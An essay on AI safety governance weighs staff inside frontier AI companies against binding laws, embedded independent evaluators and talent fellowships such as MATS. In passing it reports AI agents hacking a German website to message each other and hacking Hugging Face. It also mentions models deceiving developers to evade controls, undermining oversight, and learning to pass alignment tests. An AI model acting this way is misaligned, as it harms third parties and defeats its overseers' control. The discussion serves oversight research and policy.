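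In the comments on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Derek Shiller asked whether it would be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind worked on safety. Ellen would welcome staff who narrowed the models' purposes, as engineers do with other machines. But if a safety job was close to ceremonial, Ellen would prefer the company to leave it unfilled and admit that it was being reckless, though Ellen conceded that no company would do this. Shiller doubted that the jobs were ceremonial. He also thought capabilities researchers would take the danger more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who worried about it.

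The argument is much stronger for famous recruits than for unknown ones. Few outsiders will trust a company more because it has hired another security engineer, but they may if it hires a well-known critic. Carlsmith knew this and wrote his long explanation partly to show how limited his endorsement was. *The moral critic of the AI industry* recounts that Elmore replied with one word, "Sellout". She has since criticised other respected figures by name in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview with Shapira. This is the stigma that Baum described, and it could make some people reconsider joining. It could also discourage those who do join from explaining their reasons in public the way Carlsmith did.

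Reputation can benefit the employee as well as the employer. Cotton-Barratt pointed to a safety paper from Google DeepMind, which he thought influenced public debate far more than it would have if an unaffiliated group had published it. Elmore considered such papers toothless. A company's reputation also may not last. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, who accuses Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

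Recruiters can also lend credibility to AI companies, as Ellen argued in her complaint about the 80,000 Hours job board. The charity took down two of the jobs and restored missing links to its article on the risks, but it defended listing the others, including some that weren't in safety. 80,000 Hours revised that article later in 2024, partly because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about working for these companies.

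### Refusing together

A researcher who refuses alone gives up a large salary and may not slow AI development. Researchers who would stop if many others did might therefore keep working. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes a conditional pledge to address this problem. Signatories would work as normal until a set number of employees at every frontier company had signed, then stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months.

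The organisers would check that signatories worked where they said and keep their names secret until enough people had signed. Meanwhile, a website would show how many had signed at each company, without naming the companies. Once the pledge took effect, signatories could take leave, walk out or do only safety work. The idea comes partly from synthetic biology, where researchers agreed to stop trying to create "mirror life", organisms made from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

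A collective refusal to work would be much harder to organise in AI. The proposal covers seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and the company with the fewest worried staff could stop the pledge from taking effect. Leaving that company out would let it catch up. One commenter estimated that the developers they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people at xAI to join.

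The threshold is also hard to set, because a low one would take few people away from work and a high one might never be reached. The proposal's author also knows of no way to confirm someone's employer without risking the employer finding out. Signatories could lose their jobs, and those on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse consequences.

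The pledge isn't legally binding, either. Once enough people had signed, each would have a new temptation to stay at work, since the others' absence would slow AI down anyway. Only publishing their names would discourage this. The author hopes even a failed pledge would help by proving to governments that the industry won't restrain itself. But politicians could just as easily conclude that the people who know AI best aren't very worried.

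Governments could also try to influence researchers directly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI like Rogero, favour an international halt to frontier AI. Most plans for a halt rely on controlling the specialised chips that AI needs. In case that isn't enough, Barnett and Scher suggest studying human expertise as another "critical node". They ask whether immigration rules could attract experts to countries taking part in a halt, and whether governments could check, without invading those experts' privacy, that they weren't doing dangerous work. They pose these as research questions and don't offer a worked-out policy.

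One precedent is the effort to give former Soviet scientists incentives not to work on nuclear technology. Doing the same for AI researchers would probably cost much more, because the Soviet collapse had left many scientists badly paid, while AI companies compete for researchers with very high pay. Time may also be short. Axios reports that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, and a strike wouldn't slow development if the companies no longer needed the strikers.

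## The case for binding rules over reliance on staff

A law could do what the conditional pledge attempts without needing anyone's signature, and it would bind companies even if few of their employees were worried. People who favour binding rules object more to relying on careful staff than to having them inside the companies.

### Why a company might overrule its own staff

Most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it. Suppose that delaying a model for three months costs its developer $2 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand, and that the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage. The delay is then worth $10 billion to the world. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, the delay saves it only $1 billion on average, so a manager who thinks only about the company's money will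 release the model without waiting. Hiring better-informed staff wouldn't help, because the manager could accept all of these numbers and still make the same decision.

Competition makes the problem worse, but it also explains why some companies ask for rules. Suppose $1.5 billion of the $2 billion cost comes from customers who would switch to a rival during the delay. A law that delayed every company would then cost each one about $500 million, which is less than the $1 billion it saves. So a company that would never delay alone could sensibly support that law. These figures are invented, and executives presumably care about more than money, but the gap between the company's interests and everyone else's doesn't depend on bad intentions.

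Staff who object can also lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one who believed the firing was "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". That is one side's account, but American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so a safety team lasts only as long as management wants it.

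Staff may also know about a problem without the public finding out. In May 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into a German website and used it as a message board for each other. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks before the public found out in September. A legal duty to report such incidents would apply whether or not anyone at the company wanted to speak up.

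### From licensing to transparency and back

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and more than twenty colleagues published in July 2023, was an influential early proposal for binding rules. Several of them worked at AI companies, including OpenAI. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that others soon copy the leading developers' work. They thought self-regulation would be a useful start but not enough. Governments, they said, would also need agreed safety standards, a requirement that companies register and report what they were building, and the power to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing.

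OpenAI openly supported licensing at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the political mood soon changed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the state bills that followed focused less on liability and more on transparency. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill all proposed requiring large developers to publish how they assess risks and secure their models, and the first two became law. The federal government, meanwhile, opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS.

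The European Union went further than the American states. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Binding rules for frontier companies already exist, and much of the American argument is about whether the government should also be able to stop a release.

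Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the mood in Washington last changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. A federal draft called the Great American AI Act followed in June. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. In July its sponsors turned the core of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, which liked the bill, noted that it would still override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

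### The three bills of December 2026

By the first week of December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which is a remarkable change from the summer.

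Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for models, requiring companies to get approval before each release. Both would leave testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally and before they are released. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when a model did something unintended that harmed a third party. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think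 these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

That is close to what Rogero and Elmore want from a mass refusal to work, and no engineer would have to resign. But the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt development is almost the only part of the bill that would apply immediately. Most of the rest would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those provisions wouldn't bind companies until September 2028.

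### How rules compare with people

Safety-minded staff can make only their own employer more careful, while a law would apply equally to Anthropic and to xAI, which has a tiny safety staff. But laws have gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million. A well-funded start-up with no sales could train a very capable model without being covered. Congress also cannot control what a Chinese company trains in China.

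A rule's wording can leave out the events that matter most. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a "critical safety incident" under the state laws generally has to involve actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, so agents that take over a website to swap messages might not count. The June draft dropped that requirement, but it also dropped a category in the state laws that covers a model deceiving its developers to get around their controls. An engineer who saw a model do that would immediately know it was important, however the statute classified it.

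Staff can also respond much faster than the law. An employee can raise a problem the afternoon it appears, and a decent manager can act on it that evening. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, told the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with", according to Capitol Releases. But governments aren't always slow. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 without needing a new law, and lifted them 18 days later. The episode suggests that officials with broad powers can act quickly but bluntly, and that a good law would let a regulator respond to new dangers without going back to Congress.

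Unlike an objection from staff, a law can carry a penalty, though how much that matters depends on the penalty's size. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which would barely matter to a company facing the $2 billion delay in the earlier example. The European fines are large enough to matter to any company. A power to block a release is stronger still, because the company can't just pay a fine and release anyway.

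Enforcement also requires something to measure, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that there is much yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she accepts that the danger of losing control of AI is now urgent enough for many researchers and industry leaders to want development slowed, as the Pacing the Frontier letter also demands. But she thinks talk of "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. As with an exam for developers, there are no settled methods, and when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught it to pass them.

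The difficulty of measuring a model's danger is a serious problem for licensing, but it is also a problem for safety teams, who can't easily win an argument with their managers without that evidence. Under a licensing law, the company would have to prove its case, and it might have to delay a model it can't show is safe. Without such a law, the burden falls on the staff, and the company will usually release a model unless they can show it is dangerous.

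Companies pressure staff through pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal, and governments through lobbying. A regulator's salary at least doesn't depend on a model's success. But governments also change their minds for their own reasons, as the retreat from licensing after 2023 showed. An unfriendly administration could weaken the regulator for every company at once, more easily than it could change the minds of a few hundred safety researchers.

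When a concerned employee fails to persuade a company, the harm is usually limited to that company, but often nobody outside hears about it. A bad rule is public, so critics can attack it, but it applies to the whole industry and may convince people that someone competent is in charge. Because binding rules and concerned staff have such different weaknesses, there is a reasonable argument for having both.

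### Whether governments have the people to enforce rules

Defenders of recruitment have a good reply, which is that somebody has to write and enforce the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that one plan's requirement for approval before release would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. Without them, the agency could either delay models it hadn't examined or approve them anyway.

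Few people with the right skills go into government. Stanford University's 2023 AI Index reported that about 65% of people who finished AI doctorates in North America in 2021 went into industry and 0.7% went into government. Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, and frontier companies can pay a good researcher several times that.

American attempts to close the gap haven't lasted. The Biden administration said in 2024 that it had hired more than 200 people in an AI "talent surge", but the Trump administration dismissed some of them early the next year when it cut recent recruits. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, which would bring in about 1,000 technologists for two years, with OpenAI and xAI among the partner companies. Most of that work is modernising government systems, which is useful but won't help determine whether a frontier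 model is safe to release.

Britain has done better at attracting AI researchers to government. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million and hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI and co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. The institute shows that a government can attract able people if it offers interesting work and reasonable pay. It has the expertise that an American licensing body would need, but it lacks the power to block a release.

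Charities have also tried to supply people. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded largely by Open Philanthropy, places technical fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico reported in 2023 on critics who thought this gave one funder, with its own views about catastrophic risk, too much influence over policy. The complaint has some merit, but congressional offices without such fellows would probably get more of their technical advice from company lobbyists.

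Government testing may need only a few examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier companies and suggests that, at this scale, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Assigning six examiners to each company would take thirty people. Even at $500,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year, a tiny amount compared with the cost of the models they would examine. The obstacles are therefore probably pay rules, recruitment and political will more than money. Thirty people would surely be too few for a full licensing system, however.

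Companies also know more about their models than any regulator does, which gives them an advantage when laws are written. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is hard to square with Karnofsky's view that a careful company can improve the industry's standards, and with the hope that developing frontier models will give such a company influence that leads to good legislation.

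Excluding the companies would also be unwise. If Baum is right that developers' reactions decide whether a rule works, engineers will comply only grudgingly with a law they think is ill-informed. Governments should take technical advice from companies but not let them draft the law. Only a government with its own experts can tell which advice is self-serving.

### Legal protection for employees who report dangers

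Whistleblower laws are rules that give staff more power. Laws specific to AI matter because ordinary ones mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and training a dangerous model may not break any law.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. A frontier developer can't punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell those who use it what happens to their reports. But the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on a training team who finds something alarming may not qualify. It also doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper.

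The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover many more people, including contractors and former employees. It would protect people who report security failures that could let somebody steal AI technology, or failures to respond to a substantial danger to public safety. Someone fired for making such a report could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract couldn't waive these rights. That would have mattered to the people who left OpenAI under the non-disparagement agreements it used until 2024. The June draft of the Great American AI Act also included whistleblower protections from earlier bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

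European law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission's AI Office takes their reports through a confidential channel. Once a worker shows that they made a report and were then dismissed or otherwise mistreated, the employer has to prove that it acted for some other reason. This is a big advantage, since employees rarely have documents that show why they were dismissed. But the protection covers only breaches of the law, so whistleblowers can safely report more in countries that regulate frontier AI more.

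Reporting still carries risks for employees under all of these laws. A court may order a company to rehire someone three years later, when the model in question will be long obsolete and every other employer in a small field will know the employee's name. Legal protection is probably most useful to people who were already inclined to speak, and as a warning to managers. It also brings out information only from staff who recognise a danger, so it doesn't help if everyone at the company has convinced themselves that things are fine.

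### Independent evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company but answers to somebody else could see what staff see without depending on the company for a career. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is better than testing finished models: some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo says outside tests on a final version could not have caught a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

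In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Sam Altman had promised something similar at OpenAI, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

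At OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

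The agreements also differ in what the evaluators can tell the public.

| Evaluator and company | Access | What the company can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Non-public information, though METR can disclose that there are redactions and whether its findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, and anything employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
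| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions, and the paper calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential to the deal. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and to give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

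Still, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a large gap, since Apollo argues for embedding evaluators partly because the danger starts with internal models. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz conclude that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised, though Mowshowitz is glad it is happening at all.

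METR's experience at Anthropic shows how hard it is to combine deep access with open publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had little confidential information to reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published about two weeks later, drew on much greater access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

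Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster, a reason that people who fear acceleration should have some sympathy with. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say what kind of evidence was missing. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't check whether they would have read it differently. The public therefore still has to trust METR's judgement, although that is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

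*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has given METR. Disqualifying people over friendships would rule out a large part of this small field, so that standard may be too strict for now. The last objection is much harder to answer, and it doesn't apply to government bank supervisors, whom a bank cannot dismiss.

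Funding also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic also uses Accenture as an evaluator, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Transluce avoids part of the conflict by taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves which staff can take part.

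A law could fix several of these weaknesses. The SAFE AI Act would require evaluators, have the government supply them, and tie their findings to a power to block models. Without waiting for Congress, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Whether they work for the government or a private firm, evaluators and auditors will need to understand frontier models about as well as the developers do. Most people with that knowledge already work for an AI company or one of the few groups that evaluate these models.

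## Do recruitment and training programmes put more people into safety work?

Funders have paid for courses, fellowships and student groups to relieve the shortage of people who understand frontier models. The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, now works mostly on AI and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal, a member of that team, made the case for this spending in 2026 with what people in the field call the multiplier argument. If someone spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of safety work, the friend's career will usually contribute far more than the person would have by spending that time on safety work directly.

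As Bergal says, the argument depends on how good the person's own work would have been and how easily people of similar talent can be persuaded. An outstanding researcher gives up more by recruiting than a mediocre one. Someone who recruits for a year instead of doing research breaks even if their recruits do one extra year of equally good work. If a recruit would do ten years of work that was half as good, the recruiter would break even with only a 20% chance of persuading one person.

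That threshold is low, but the calculation leaves out what the recruit gives up. One commenter asked why anyone with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety. The argument also applies to the recruit, who could do more good by recruiting others than by doing research. If everyone followed it, nobody would do any research. So the argument can show only that recruiting may be better than research when there are too few recruiters.

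Bergal thinks many of the people METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring could do more good by founding or helping to lead a capacity-building organisation. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two options. Shlegeris told her he didn't know how many of them could do this, but that those who could should strongly consider it.

Recruits can also do harm. A commenter suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all roughly grew out of efforts to get people interested in catastrophic risk, in which case capacity building has probably made things much worse. Bergal replied that, by the same reasoning, those efforts must also get credit for the whole movement to prevent a catastrophe. She thinks that without them the world would have faced the same technology less prepared. Nobody can settle this dispute, but it matters less for new programmes, because a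 course starting now could hardly speed up such a large industry as much as OpenAI's founding did.

### What people in the field say influenced them

Bergal's main evidence that persuasion works is two surveys, from 2020 and 2023. Her team asked a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. Those surveyed included employees of AI companies, staff at research and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers.

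In 2023, 329 respondents listed their four most important influences without seeing any suggestions, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Another influence, named by 11%, was Yudkowsky's writing, which people can read without a programme.

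These answers are better evidence than a tick-box form would have produced, but they can't show how often persuasion fails. Eighty-two people named a university group. That would be a success rate of about 8% if such groups had reached 1,000 students in all, but only 0.08% if they had reached 100,000. The survey results would look the same in either case, because the sample didn't include students who lost interest and did something else, or any who might have joined the field if a pushy organiser hadn't put them off.

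The survey also can't show what the 82 would have done without the group, since students who join a group about AI risk are presumably already curious about it. The career stories Bergal published with the results have the same weakness, because she chose people she thought were doing important work.

One of the stories suggests that a programme can help someone already in the field to start a new organisation, which a headcount would miss. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and later began a machine-learning PhD to prepare for safety work. In 2023 he paused it to join the MATS fellowship, then founded Apollo Research. He says in publicity for MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme.

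### How MATS selects, trains and places people

MATS applicants start with a form that takes an hour or two. According to MATS, those who get further may face reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on which mentors they want to work with. The programme's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

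Fellows then spend 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, mostly in Berkeley or London. In summer 2026 each received $15,000, another $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals. About three-quarters usually go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS chooses them based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work.

The mentors are also the main route to a job. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists mentors from groups such as Anthropic's alignment team, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a mentor who has watched a fellow work for three months can hire or recommend them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who trusted direct experience of working with a candidate more than credentials, interviews or publications. So a fellowship is partly a long job trial, and it saves employers some of the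 work of finding good people even when it doesn't change anyone's career.

### Where the fellows go

In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had attended its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% said they were working on AI alignment or control, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. The independent researchers may include people with a grant and a promising project, but also people who couldn't find a job.

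The response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Of about 157 alumni, 56 reported doing alignment work. The true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing it, and 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people whose careers have gone well are probably keener to answer.

Two years later, MATS gave a similar figure in a 2026 announcement. It said that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field.

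Chris Clay examined more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and also found that about 80% were in safety work. He produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of safety work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) treats the figure cautiously for that reason, and suspects that short or remote programmes do worse than MATS. Clay also found that 21.5% of the people he studied had attended at least one other fellowship. If each programme counts these people among its own successes, adding up the programmes' totals will count them more than once.

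Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Some of them may do security or policy work. The estimate excludes fellows on the safety teams, though critics like Rogero object to those jobs too.

Only one of the 72 respondents to the 2024 survey reported working on capabilities. More recently, a member of MATS's staff said that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio would put about 10% in capabilities. The same person thought that even adding one safety researcher for every hundred capabilities researchers might do no net harm. Anyone who thinks most safety research is useless would want a far better ratio, because a programme's safety work would then do little to offset any faster capabilities work.

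### From placements to added people

Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them enter safety work. If 60 would have done so anyway, the programme has added 20 people to the field. Suppose also that each place costs $50,000, an invented figure, though MATS's stipend and computing budget alone come to $27,000. The programme then costs $5 million, which is $62,500 for each person who enters safety work and $250,000 for each person added. The second figure depends on how many would have entered safety work anyway, which nobody knows.

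| Fellows who would have entered safety work anyway | People added | Cost per added person |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | $125,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $250,000 |
| 70 | 10 | $500,000 |
| 78 | 2 | $2.5 million |

Funders can't tell which row of the table a programme is in from its 80% figure alone. More selective programmes may be further down the table, because they admit people who have many other ways into the field.

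The most serious published attempt to estimate how many people's careers a programme changed concerns AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams. Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research looked up 101 people who had attended three of its camps. Twenty-one of them had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp projects. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

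An evaluation of the camp concluded that it adds 5–10% of its participants to the field, far below the 71% of survey respondents who had a safety job or side project. With about 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, each added researcher would cost $6,000 to $60,000.

Only four of the 249 people who had attended the camp told the survey that it had been pivotal. On the more pessimistic assumption that the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the rate is 1.6% and each added researcher costs roughly $37,000 to $187,000. Even the figure of eight people depends on judgement, since some of them might have published anyway. Arb disclosed that the camp's organisers commissioned the study and that its own directors had attended the camp. Still, the organisers published an estimate that makes the camp look much less effective than a placement rate would.

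An added candidate doesn't always mean an added worker, either. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, points out that the candidate must also take a job that nobody equally good would have taken. Replaceability, used earlier to excuse the employee, counts against the programme here. If half of the 20 added people in the example beat equally good candidates to their jobs, the field has gained ten workers at a cost of $500,000 each.

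Programmes may also help by getting people into the field sooner. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't aim for every placement to depend on the programme. If the 60 people who would have entered the field anyway arrive six months sooner, the programme has added 30 person-years of work.

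### The comparison that no programme has published

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who hadn't taken part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact said 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role.

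When programmes consider what would have happened without them, they ask their participants. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean only a small chance.

Thomas-Walters was more struck by the 30% of MATS alumni who would have come without a stipend, since people that motivated might well have entered the field anyway. That suspicion is reasonable, though someone willing to work unpaid may still not know how to find a mentor.

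A better test would compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed, and check how many in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Programmes already score their applicants and reject most of them, so this comparison is possible. The two groups should be nearly the same apart from the fellowship. Most of the outcomes are public on sites such as LinkedIn, so the study wouldn't need a survey, though past applicants might have to consent to this use of their scores.

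The main difficulty is sample size. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a difference between 80% and 60% of people working in safety would take about 80 people on each side of the admissions cutoff, and detecting a difference between 80% and 70% would take nearly 300 on each side. Even MATS, with 120 fellows in its summer 2026 programme, has too few people close to the cutoff in one year, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programmes.

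Many people who just miss one fellowship will get into another. Comparing applicants who just missed MATS with those who just got in would therefore measure how much better MATS is than the next-best programme. That is useful for deciding whether to expand MATS, but it provides little evidence about whether fellowships work in general.

An organiser of ML4Good, which runs short courses, raised a different objection, that the programme exists mostly for the best three people in a class of about 15. Those three may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison at the cut-off leaves them out. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. These points can both be right. The extra people a programme brings into the field might come mostly from the bottom of its intake, while those at the top do better work because of it. Counting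 jobs would capture only the first effect.

Other commenters proposed choosing fellows by lottery from the best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer and insist on choosing whom they work with, and that a lottery could waste their time when AGI may be only a few years away. This is a fair objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's design, which needs only old records and wouldn't change who gets a place.

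Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail but hasn't published the results. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, MATS describes its understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be".

### Whether selection finds the right people

If programmes could predict who would do valuable work, they could justify rejecting nearly everyone else. The most detailed evidence on whether they can comes from *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis dated May 2026 that appears to use MATS's internal records. It has no named author and isn't on MATS's website, so its numbers deserve less trust than those in the programme's published reports.

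According to this analysis, a coding test predicted fairly well who got into MATS. An applicant who got in had a 70–78% chance of having scored higher than one who didn't. But in three cohorts, fellows' scores had almost no relation to their mentors' later ratings of them. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

That conclusion may be too hasty, because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, most of whom had presumably done well on the test. Height is a poor guide to scoring in professional basketball, but only because nearly all the players are tall. The low scorers MATS rejected might have struggled.

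In a companion analysis, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, several parts of the application together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. (The text gives less than 25% for all three, which contradicts its table.) With so few people, the differences between cohorts could easily be chance.

Mentors' ratings are also only a proxy for later success. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers early on and again in retrospect. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. Of the two who did best, one was first rated "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

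If selection is this unreliable, programmes are turning away many people who would have done well. Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that some leave places empty, and suggests that fellowships refer good candidates to each other.

### What employers say they lack

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. The whole field had only a little over a thousand full-time workers in 2025. Employers still complain of a shortage because they mostly want different people from those completing fellowships.

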